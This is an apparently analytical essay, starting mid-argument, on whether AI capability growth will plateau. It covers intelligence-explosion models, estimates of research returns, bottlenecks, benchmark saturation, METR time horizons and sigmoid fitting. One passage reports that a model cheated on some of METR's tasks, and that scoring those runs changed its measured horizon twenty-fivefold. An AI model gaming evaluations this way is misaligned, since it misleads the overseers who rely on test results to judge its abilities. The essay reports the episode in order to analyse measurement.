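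Here k is a constant. The second condition holds because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

At r = 0.7, each doubling of A takes about 2.7 times as much research as the doubling before it. Twice as many researchers share the work, so it takes 1.35 times as long. At r = 1.2, the next doubling takes only 1.8 times as much research, and twice as many researchers finish it in 11% less time. In general each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the previous one. If the first takes 30 days, the later ones take:

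| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 98 days | 435 days | 23 years |
| 1.0 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 1.2 | 27 days | 19 days | 11 days | 3 days |

When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling, so diminishing returns alone do not produce a plateau in the strict sense. By the start of a doubling that takes 23 years, which people could fairly call a near stop, the software would be about half a million times better than at the outset. The model starts when systems can already do all AI research as well as people, so even the slowdown would come above human level in that field.

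An older post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives an even gloomier example. It responds to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The post cites the diminishing returns to computing power in chess and supposes that the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then rise barely faster than in a straight line. This is a good objection to Good's claim, but intelligence would still keep rising rather than level off.

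In the model, r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely. At r = 1.2, for example, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that there is also a practical obstacle, because such growth requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, and developers currently need months to train a leading model. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, they could train a system in a third of the time with the equivalent of ten times the compute.

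The larger weakness is the starting point. A model that begins with full automation cannot tell us whether developers will achieve it.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought reports estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, of 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for chess, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. For vision, the most relevant of these, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates use the number of researchers as a rough measure of effort, and nobody knows how much the average researcher's quality changed.

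Forethought raises its best guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware was also growing during the historical progress. More hardware let researchers run more and larger experiments, and they might have found much less with a fixed stock of chips. The dividing line of 1 is well inside the final range.

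According to the November essay, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, but r already accounts for this growing difficulty. Even at r = 1.2, each doubling takes more research than the last. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

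Cunningham and colleagues examine how fast that supply grows. Forethought's model assumes that doubling the software doubles the research effort, which may be reasonable once machines do everything but is not true today. Cunningham and colleagues put r at roughly 1, because the efficiency of AI software and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that improving software efficiency by about 15% raises a model's ECI by one point. For the loop to accelerate without more staff or chips, each extra ECI point would therefore have to increase research effort by at least 15%.

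One estimate of how close AI is to this threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. In the simple model, effort would then grow a little more than half as fast as the software, and each doubling would take about 35% longer than the previous one, as it does when r = 0.7.

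The 9% estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the same calculation gives only 2 to 4% per point. The loop would then have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach the threshold, which is close to Naam's own conclusion of 5 to 10 times. But averaging over 16 points could also understate the recent gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have brought 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect per point is rising.

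In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* Naam also argues that adding agents speeds up work on many problems but that the returns diminish very quickly on harder ones. If doubling the number of AI researchers raised useful effort by only 41%, r would have to exceed 2 for the loop to accelerate progress, and 2 is the top of Forethought's range. Naam concedes that the experimental data are thin.

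Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's analysis, revised his views after METR's report on Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate its own research sooner than he had thought, and considers an intelligence explosion moderately more likely. He divides the loop into three steps:

- **From capability to research labour.** This step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in the amount of useful labour.
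- **From labour to total research effort.** Additional labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute. That rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck later, which he always found more plausible.
- **From effort to capability.** This step is a little stronger than he had believed, since some of the recent progress came from AI research simply becoming easier.

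Davidson still thinks it "could go either way", but he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop doesn't accelerate. That speed-up may matter more to the question of a plateau than the exact value of r. If budgets could keep growing for only four more years and full automation arrived after the first, the remaining three would bring as much progress as six to nine years at the earlier pace.

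### Bottlenecks

Diminishing returns slow the loop down without stopping it, but a bottleneck can stop it altogether. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI researchers know how to make only one of them cheaper. The total cost can never fall below $50 million, so efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training it is good at and progress then stalls because of the remaining parts. A part can also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become only twice as fast.

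A stall of this kind is not necessarily a plateau. If people are still better than AI at improving the other process, they can keep working on it, as they did before AI could help. Progress would fall back towards its earlier speed, which was already fairly fast.

Dependence on scale is a harder problem. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many past advances in algorithms paid off mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version, a better algorithm has no effect until developers have enough compute to exploit it:

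C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A further adds nothing. In this case automated research would produce a true plateau, and its height would depend on how much compute developers could afford. They may run out of money before systems reach human level on some tasks and after systems pass it on others.

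Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities more likely in the near term than one in "broad" capabilities. Systems might improve quickly at programming, mathematics and the parts of AI research that a program can score, while their judgement improves slowly. Performance on judgement tasks could then plateau near human level even with the feedback loop at full strength.

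### How much room there is above us

Progress must eventually stop, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do. At that limit r would be zero, and further research would achieve nothing. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first systems that can replace human researchers. Humans were the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, but they are not necessarily the most intelligent possible. The first systems to replace researchers will also probably have used far more compute in training than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room to train them more efficiently.

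The brain is also far from the limits set by physics. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at that minimum is enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Even if each of Erdil's 10^15 operations needed a thousand erasures, the same power could support almost 7,000 times as many operations. A data centre can also use far more than 20 watts.

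However, more operations do not always raise performance, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the best humans. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player of draughts (checkers), lost fewer than ten competitive games in over four decades. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A machine of unlimited intelligence could therefore have done little better against careful opponents than Tinsley did. Forecasting may be similar where events depend largely on chance. Nobody knows how much of judgement is like draughts and how much is like Go, in which even top professionals played far below the best possible level.

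Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to quantify the limits of software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Davidson later said he had asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain's level, and then had others review their guesses. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should have been much wider, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. A wider range also makes it harder to rule out a limit close to human level.

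## The case that present measures cannot show a plateau

Forecasts of an early plateau and forecasts of runaway progress both rely on charts of test results. A sceptic about measurement can accept the results and still doubt that the charts show whether progress is slowing. Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of a curve depends partly on the chosen scale. Tests also have ceilings, which can be lower than the nominal maximum score.

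### Different scales, different shapes

Test results are good evidence of which AI system is better, but they don't reliably show by how much, because ability has no standard unit like the metre. Similarly, a restaurant critic can rank three chefs without being able to say whether the best is as far ahead of the second as the second is of the third. Telling whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires comparing the sizes of successive improvements.

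Epoch AI puts the growth of its index at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That growth plots as a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizon doubles every few months, so its curve keeps getting steeper. But the two charts show much the same progress on different scales. As a rule of thumb, five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure.

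Suppose the best systems gain exactly 15 index points every year. By the same rule, their time horizon doubles three times a year. The last column gives their scores on an invented test with a maximum of 100%.

| | Index | Time horizon | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | 15 minutes | 12% |
| Year 1 | 145 | 2 hours | 50% |
| Year 2 | 160 | 16 hours | 88% |
| Year 3 | 175 | 128 hours | 98% |
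| Year 4 | 190 | 1,024 hours | 99.8% |

Progress is steady on the index. Measured in hours, it accelerates, with the fourth year adding 512 times as much as the first. On the test, the systems improve quickly for two years and then appear to plateau.

Growth can appear to slow on one scale and accelerate on another, even when both are calculated correctly. If the yearly gain on the index shrinks from 15 points to 12, 9 and then 6, anyone reading the index will report a marked slowdown. Over the same four years, the time horizon grows by about 2, 9, 26 and 48 hours, so anyone counting hours will report an acceleration.

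A complete stop in capability growth is the exception. A scale is strictly rising if it gives equally capable systems the same value and more capable systems higher values. The line on any such scale is therefore flat exactly when capability stands still.

A near stop on one scale may not be a near stop on another. A gain of one index point a year is less than a tenth of the recent pace, and most people would call it a plateau, but the same gain measured in hours is still growth of about 15% a year. Anyone who counts a near stop as a plateau therefore has to say which scale they are using.

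### Is an hour always an hour?

The time horizon has the advantage of using a real unit, hours of work, which employers pay for, but it is an odd measure of ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If hours measured ability directly, AI would have progressed as much in those two months as in its whole previous history. It seems more likely that a somewhat harder task takes people much longer.

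METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, to the results of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI than shorter ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

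The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had held back from the fitting. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, while the methods nearly agree for the strongest systems. The correction therefore matters more for interpreting progress in the GPT-4 era than for interpreting recent progress.

The curve could also bend the other way, with difficulty rising more steeply as tasks get longer, which is the worrying possibility for anyone looking for a plateau. The steeper the curve, the more slowly steady progress extends the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than those in METR's collection should keep to the straight line. If going from a one-week task to a two-week task raised the difficulty as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours does now, the next doubling of the horizon would take more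 than three times as long as usual, about a year, even though the systems were improving as fast as before.

Observers could check for this by comparing horizons with direct estimates of ability. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. Once rescaled, these estimates almost coincide with METR's published horizons, so METR's chart may already work as a chart of ability. If horizons stalled on a future collection of tasks while the ability estimates kept rising, the most likely cause would be a steep stretch in the scale. The ability estimates have no natural unit either, but they would show if progress stopped. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself, since their method does not use release dates.

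Epoch's index does not depend on human time, but the size of the gains it shows depends on the S-curve that Epoch assumes for every test. On the standard version of that curve, a rise in score from 50% to 73% counts for as much as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different curve could fit the scores about equally well and make some gains larger and others smaller.

The tests also change over time, because their designers want to separate the models of the day. Around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, designers produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these tests separate reasoning models more finely than the older tests separated earlier models, the index would have shown faster growth even if progress had been steady. METR's collection combines short, simple actions with longer tasks, and may have a similar discontinuity where the two kinds of task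 meet. Both measures show progress speeding up around then, but they may share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

It is still meaningful to ask whether progress is slowing, as long as people choose a scale because it relates to what they care about, preferably before they see which way the curve bends. Someone worried about jobs can reasonably count hours of work, and someone worried about cyberattacks can count the networks a system breaks into.

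### When a test can no longer separate systems

A complete stop looks the same on every strictly rising scale, but a test is no longer such a scale once it is saturated.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest the test seems to allow. They call it stagnated if the top models are tied well below that ceiling. An outsider needs this distinction because a tie at 40% might reflect a limit of the systems, while a tie at 99% almost certainly reflects a limit of the test. The researchers concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart because good estimates of a test's noise and true ceiling are rare.

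In practice they measure only how close the leaders are:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the margin of error of the difference between those scores. S is close to 1 when the two models are tied and close to 0 when their scores clearly differ. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an S of at least 0.7.

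The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on one setting. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions in each test instead of the number itself. If the best model scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%, counting the test as 100 questions gives an S of about 0.82, which is highly saturated. Counting all 10,000 gives an S of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full question counts for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories.

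Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the formula favours large tests because their margins of error are smaller. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to settle the matter. Benchmarks with open answers were no less saturated than those with multiple choice.

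The results also cannot show how many tests progress has stopped on. The formula compares five models at one moment. If five companies improve at the same rate, their models stay tied and the test counts as saturated, even if all five score far higher than their predecessors did a year ago. Detecting a stop requires comparing successive models over time.

### Why half right is best

A test loses its power to separate systems well before anyone gets full marks. Under the S-curve in METR's method, if a system's ability rises by a small amount d (measured in log-odds, the quantity on the left of METR's equation), its chance p of solving a given task rises by about p(1 − p)d. The result of a single attempt is partly luck, with a variance of p(1 − p). The information in the attempt is the square of the change divided by the variance of the luck:

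(p(1 − p)d)² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)d²

The information a task gives about a system's ability is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of solving the task. This is largest, at 0.25, when the system solves such tasks half the time. At a 95% success rate it falls to 0.0475, so a tester needs about 5.3 times as many tasks for the same precision, and at 99% about 25 times as many.

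Suppose a system's ability rises by half a unit between two versions. On a hundred tasks that the first version solved half the time, the new one will typically solve about 62. On a hundred that the first version solved 95% of the time, the new one will typically solve about 97. Twelve extra successes are a fairly clear sign of improvement, while two could easily be luck. A test on which systems succeed only 5% of the time is just as uninformative, so scores on a very hard new test can also look flat at first.

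Repeating the attempts does not improve precision much. METR runs each system on a task several times, and if those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. A system that has failed a task once will probably fail it again, so a sixth attempt adds little information to the first. Only more tasks of suitable difficulty will restore the precision, and those are hardest to write for frontier systems.

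### Wrong answer keys

A test's ceiling can also be lower than it looks. According to Lee, the multiple-choice test MMLU has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a system can hardly score above 93% without cheating. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Someone who didn't know about the errors might think the systems had stalled with 7% of the test still to master.

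Harder tests are more likely to have wrong answers in their answer keys, because fewer people can check them. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and cut the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Not every error makes a correct answer count as wrong. But if a quarter of a test's recorded answers were wrong, an infallible mathematician would score 75%, and scores that levelled off that far below the maximum would look like a limit of the systems.

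SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, had a different kind of faulty answer key. Akhtar and colleagues explain that the tests used to mark solutions can be too narrow and reject repairs that work. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found such flaws in at least 59.4%. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If those problems rejected every correct repair, an honest programmer could score at most about 84%.

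Yet the best reported scores have come close to 100%. Some correct repairs presumably pass, but a model that has seen the accepted repair in training is much more likely to produce it. Prior exposure can therefore hide the ceiling that the faulty tests create. It can also hide a plateau, because scores keep rising as models become familiar with the problems, whether or not they have become better programmers.

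### METR's first collection of tasks runs out

METR's collection has no maximum score in the usual sense, but it still needs tasks that the best systems fail. It originally had 170 tasks, only 14 of them eight hours or longer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an uncertainty range that extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data.

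In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged version as nearly saturated. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate of its horizon was then about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

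*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, describes the same problem in terms of what AI systems can already do. Of the 19 software tasks in the data that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler, each of which might take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would have suggested.

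METR could only place Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours and reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

Measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then raised a problem that more tasks would not have solved. In June 2026 METR gave the model's horizon as 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes rather than failures. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The scoring rule alone could therefore determine whether the results show a plateau or rapid progress.

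Confirming a six-month stop requires telling apart two horizons that differ by a factor of 2.8, but the range for Opus 4.6's horizon spans a factor of 13. This comparison slightly overstates the problem for METR, because two models that attempt the same tasks share much of the error. If the long tasks are unusually easy, both horizons come out too high, but the ratio between them is less affected. This helps only if there are enough tasks that one model solves and the other does not, and with five tasks at the top, there may be none.

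### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's November update uses TH2, a new collection of longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that frontier models can complete reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the four months usually given for the earlier collection. Over a year, the faster rate gives a tenfold increase and the slower one an eightfold increase.

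Lee had explained in April why such tasks would be hard to add. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and the usual four attempts cost at least $32,000. Few experienced programmers can take a month off to make an attempt. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the cost of timing people on tasks of that length doubles at the same rate.

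The obvious way to save that money is to estimate how long a task would take instead of timing people. METR already did this for some tasks in the first collection, and Newsroom America describes the times of the added tasks as estimates. The effect of errors in the estimates depends on whether they are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If all the estimates are twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. If they are right for five-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for week-long ones, the trend is wrong. A real increase from 5 hours to 40 would appear as an increase from 5 to 80, and a doubling time of 4.8 months would appear as 3.6.

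A true stop in progress would still be visible despite either kind of error, because successive models of equal ability would still succeed and fail on the same tasks. The estimates can distort the speed of progress much more easily than they can hide its end. The new collection is therefore better at confirming that growth has continued than at measuring its rate to within a few weeks. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

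When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the three oldest models kept their old values. The faster recent doubling time is also similar in both versions of the reporting, at four months in one and 3.6 months in the other. These checks are not fully independent, but they make it less likely that one unusual batch of tasks produced the curve.

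They don't answer Witkin, whose main complaint in *Against the METR graph* is about realism. He points out that METR's original tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely punish mistakes or limit resources. He also thinks METR timed too small and too biased a sample of people. The sampling complaint casts more doubt on the hours than on the trend, since slow testers would stretch every model's horizon alike. The realism complaint is more serious for recognising a plateau, because systems might stop improving at messy work while they kept improving at tidy tasks, and the chart would go on rising. Naam argues from laboratories' own figures that real work already lags well behind. The open-ended tasks in the new collection partly address this problem.

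### Linking tests together

The natural way to address these ceilings is to link many tests, as Epoch's index does, so that harder tests can measure progress after easier ones saturate.

The invented test in the table illustrates how far each link reaches. Its scores stay between 5% and 95% over about 44 index points, or a little over three years at 14 points a year. Many real tests have a shorter range, which fits Epoch's finding that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Linking therefore extends the scale as long as designers release a harder test every year or two, as they have so far.

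Combining tests into an index does not extend the scale beyond the hardest test that still separates the leading models. If only two tests in the index still separate them, a new model's position depends almost entirely on those two, however many others contribute to the scores of older models. If both are mathematics tests, the top of the index mostly measures mathematics. If no one published a harder test for two years, the index could flatten with no change in the pace of progress. Anyone who sees it flatten should first check how many of its tests the leading models could still score higher on.

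The links also add some uncertainty, but probably not enough to hide a long stop. If each link introduces an independent error of two points, the combined error after four links is about four points, or three to four months of progress at the recent pace. A year-long stop would leave the index 14 points below its trend. A slight change of pace would be harder to detect. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The difference from Epoch's 14 might reflect faster progress, or only the different version and starting date.

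METR's investigation of Anthropic gives some evidence of what such an index can detect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR used the company's own benchmark index and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. A fall from the normal pace to zero is about as large a change as a rise to twice the normal pace, so the index should also have shown a stop of similar length.

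METR warned that the earlier pace might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it might overstate the real improvement. Adding more tasks of that kind would not fix this. The index could keep rising on mathematics and code after systems had stopped improving at judgement tasks.

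## Whether a bend can be read from the curve, and how soon

Better tests would remove only some of these difficulties. Even with a perfect measure of capability, foreseeing a plateau from the curve alone would require spotting the coming bend while growth still looks exponential. The early signs are faint, as the algebra of the sigmoid shows.

### What early data contain

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve:

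y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is the measured quantity, such as the time horizon, and t is the date. L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, when y is half of L.

Long before t₀, the term with e is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes almost nothing. The formula becomes

y ≈ L·e^(−k·t₀) × e^(kt)

which is ordinary exponential growth. The speed of growth gives k, and the height of the curve gives the product L·e^(−k·t₀), but nothing in the early data separates L from t₀. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the product unchanged. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a ceiling a thousand times higher produces the same early curve with an inflection point only 40 months later.

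In the table below, a time horizon starts at about one hour and at first doubles every four months. All figures are in hours.

| Month | No ceiling | Ceiling of 400 | Ceiling of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| 24 | 64 | 55 | 25 |
| 28 | 128 | 97 | 30 |

The gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it started from depends only on how close the curve is to its ceiling. If y is the curve's current level and L is its ceiling, the gap is −log₂(1 − y/L) doublings. It is 0.32 doublings at a fifth of the ceiling and one doubling at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point. If the exponential doubles every four months, the logistic curve takes eight months to rise from a fifth of its ceiling to half.

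A shortfall of 0.32 doublings is smaller than the error in a typical measurement. *How to game the METR plot* gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 3.5 doublings wide and implies a standard error of about 0.9. Even with an error of half a doubling, one model at a fifth of the ceiling would look like any other model slightly below the trend. Averaging over several models is of limited help, because the analyst has to estimate k from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential will account for most of such a small shortfall.

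The doubling time of a logistic curve lengthens throughout. If it starts at four months, it reaches five at a fifth of the ceiling and eight at the inflection point. METR's doubling time has shortened, from about seven months over the whole period since 2019 to about four recently. A single logistic curve in hours cannot have a shortening doubling time, so it describes the record so far poorly. There could still be a ceiling, because growth need not slow gradually before reaching one.

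### Brakes that come on late

A logistic curve slows in a particular way, and real processes may not. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write the growth of any sigmoid as

growth = k × H(y) × y

where H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L. Stuart Armstrong explains this choice with an epidemic in his earlier post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. If everyone meets random members of the population, then once half of them have been infected, half of each patient's contacts can no longer catch the disease, and growth per patient is half what it was. But people mostly meet the same friends and colleagues, and they change their behaviour when they are frightened. The true damping term could have almost any shape, and its effect on the early data may be negligible.

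Sandberg and colleagues give an extreme example in which H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then begins to fall. Growth is exactly exponential up to that point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before it would give no information about the ceiling. A curve like this with a four-month doubling time would double every four months until it reached 50% of its ceiling, then reach 80% four months later and 94% four months after that.

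Some limits on AI could work like this. A developer who has used half of the world's usable text can train on the other half just as well, so a shortage might have little effect until the text has nearly run out. Funding could also stop suddenly if lenders lost confidence. Even careful measurement of past growth cannot reveal a limit that has not yet taken effect.

Curve-fitting software will produce a date for the inflection point and a ceiling even from data that end before the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues find that these early fits tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In their simulated epidemic, the predicted turning point moved later with each new forecast until the real one arrived. They therefore advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason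 to think that growth was strongly damped from the beginning.

Knowing something about the mechanism behind a curve, such as its growth rate, should help in estimating its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested this in 500 simulations, each using five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. This result is less encouraging than it looks, because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so a method that ignored the data would have averaged 1.

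Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker studied the same problem on a larger scale in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitting some 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb for a fit's accuracy assumes that the data cover at least half the S-curve's range and that each point is precise to better than 10%. A logistic curve reaches half its range at the inflection point, by which time growth is already slowing. The time horizon is also measured far less precisely than the rule requires, since an error of half a doubling is about 40%.

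Epidemiologists have tried to detect such bends, usually with daily counts and a fairly good idea of the mechanism. In the Brazilian Zika outbreak of 2015–16, estimates of the epidemic's final size settled only once the data extended slightly past the turning point, according to *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, a study of SARS in Toronto, found that its method could detect the outbreak's three turning points five to ten days after they happened. One of them was an escalation, when the outbreak took off again a month after its first wave had levelled off in March 2003.

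### An inflection point in June 2025?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania, is the most prominent attempt to find the bend in AI progress. It uses METR's 50% time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not bend until far in the future, but the sigmoid fitted in this paper had already bent on 6 June 2025.

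Much of the difference comes from how the two fits measure error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting two minutes for a model that managed one is as bad as predicting four hours for a model that managed two. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in units of time, so the two-hour miss counts 14,400 times as much as the one-minute miss (120 squared). The five models from 2025 therefore largely determine the curve, despite the six years of earlier data. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, which is a lot for a fit that depends mainly on five points.

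The sigmoid's mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the unit is minutes, as the sizes suggest, the sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. But Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error and used an extra parameter, while METR did not choose its curve to minimise it. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair and that they tested both curves on the same data used to fit them.

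A better test is to compare the curve with later results. Ge and colleagues do not state its ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which they place in early June 2025. METR gave o3, from April, a horizon of 92 minutes and Grok 4, from July, about 113, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve must therefore have been at a little over 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

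Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data. METR's estimate of its time horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes, was already public when the paper appeared in February, and it was about 45% above the paper's ceiling of 200 minutes. That estimate alone did not rule out the ceiling, because its confidence interval included 200 minutes. But METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

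Part of that rise came from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the predicted ceiling in the same proportion would put it at about five hours, but the low end of the uncertainty range for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours. Even with this adjustment, the prediction failed within half a year of the last model in the data.

### Stacked sigmoids

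Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which progress comes from successive technologies that each follow their own S-curve. They use two of them. One is the base model, which developers improved mainly by adding data and making models larger, and the other is the training that teaches models to reason at length. The two multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

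The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each technology contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took over just as base models were flattening, and the combined curve kept looking exponential. Once reasoning flattened too, progress would stop unless someone found a third technology.

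The idea fits the lull in OpenAI's pretraining measure, during which reasoning models raced ahead.

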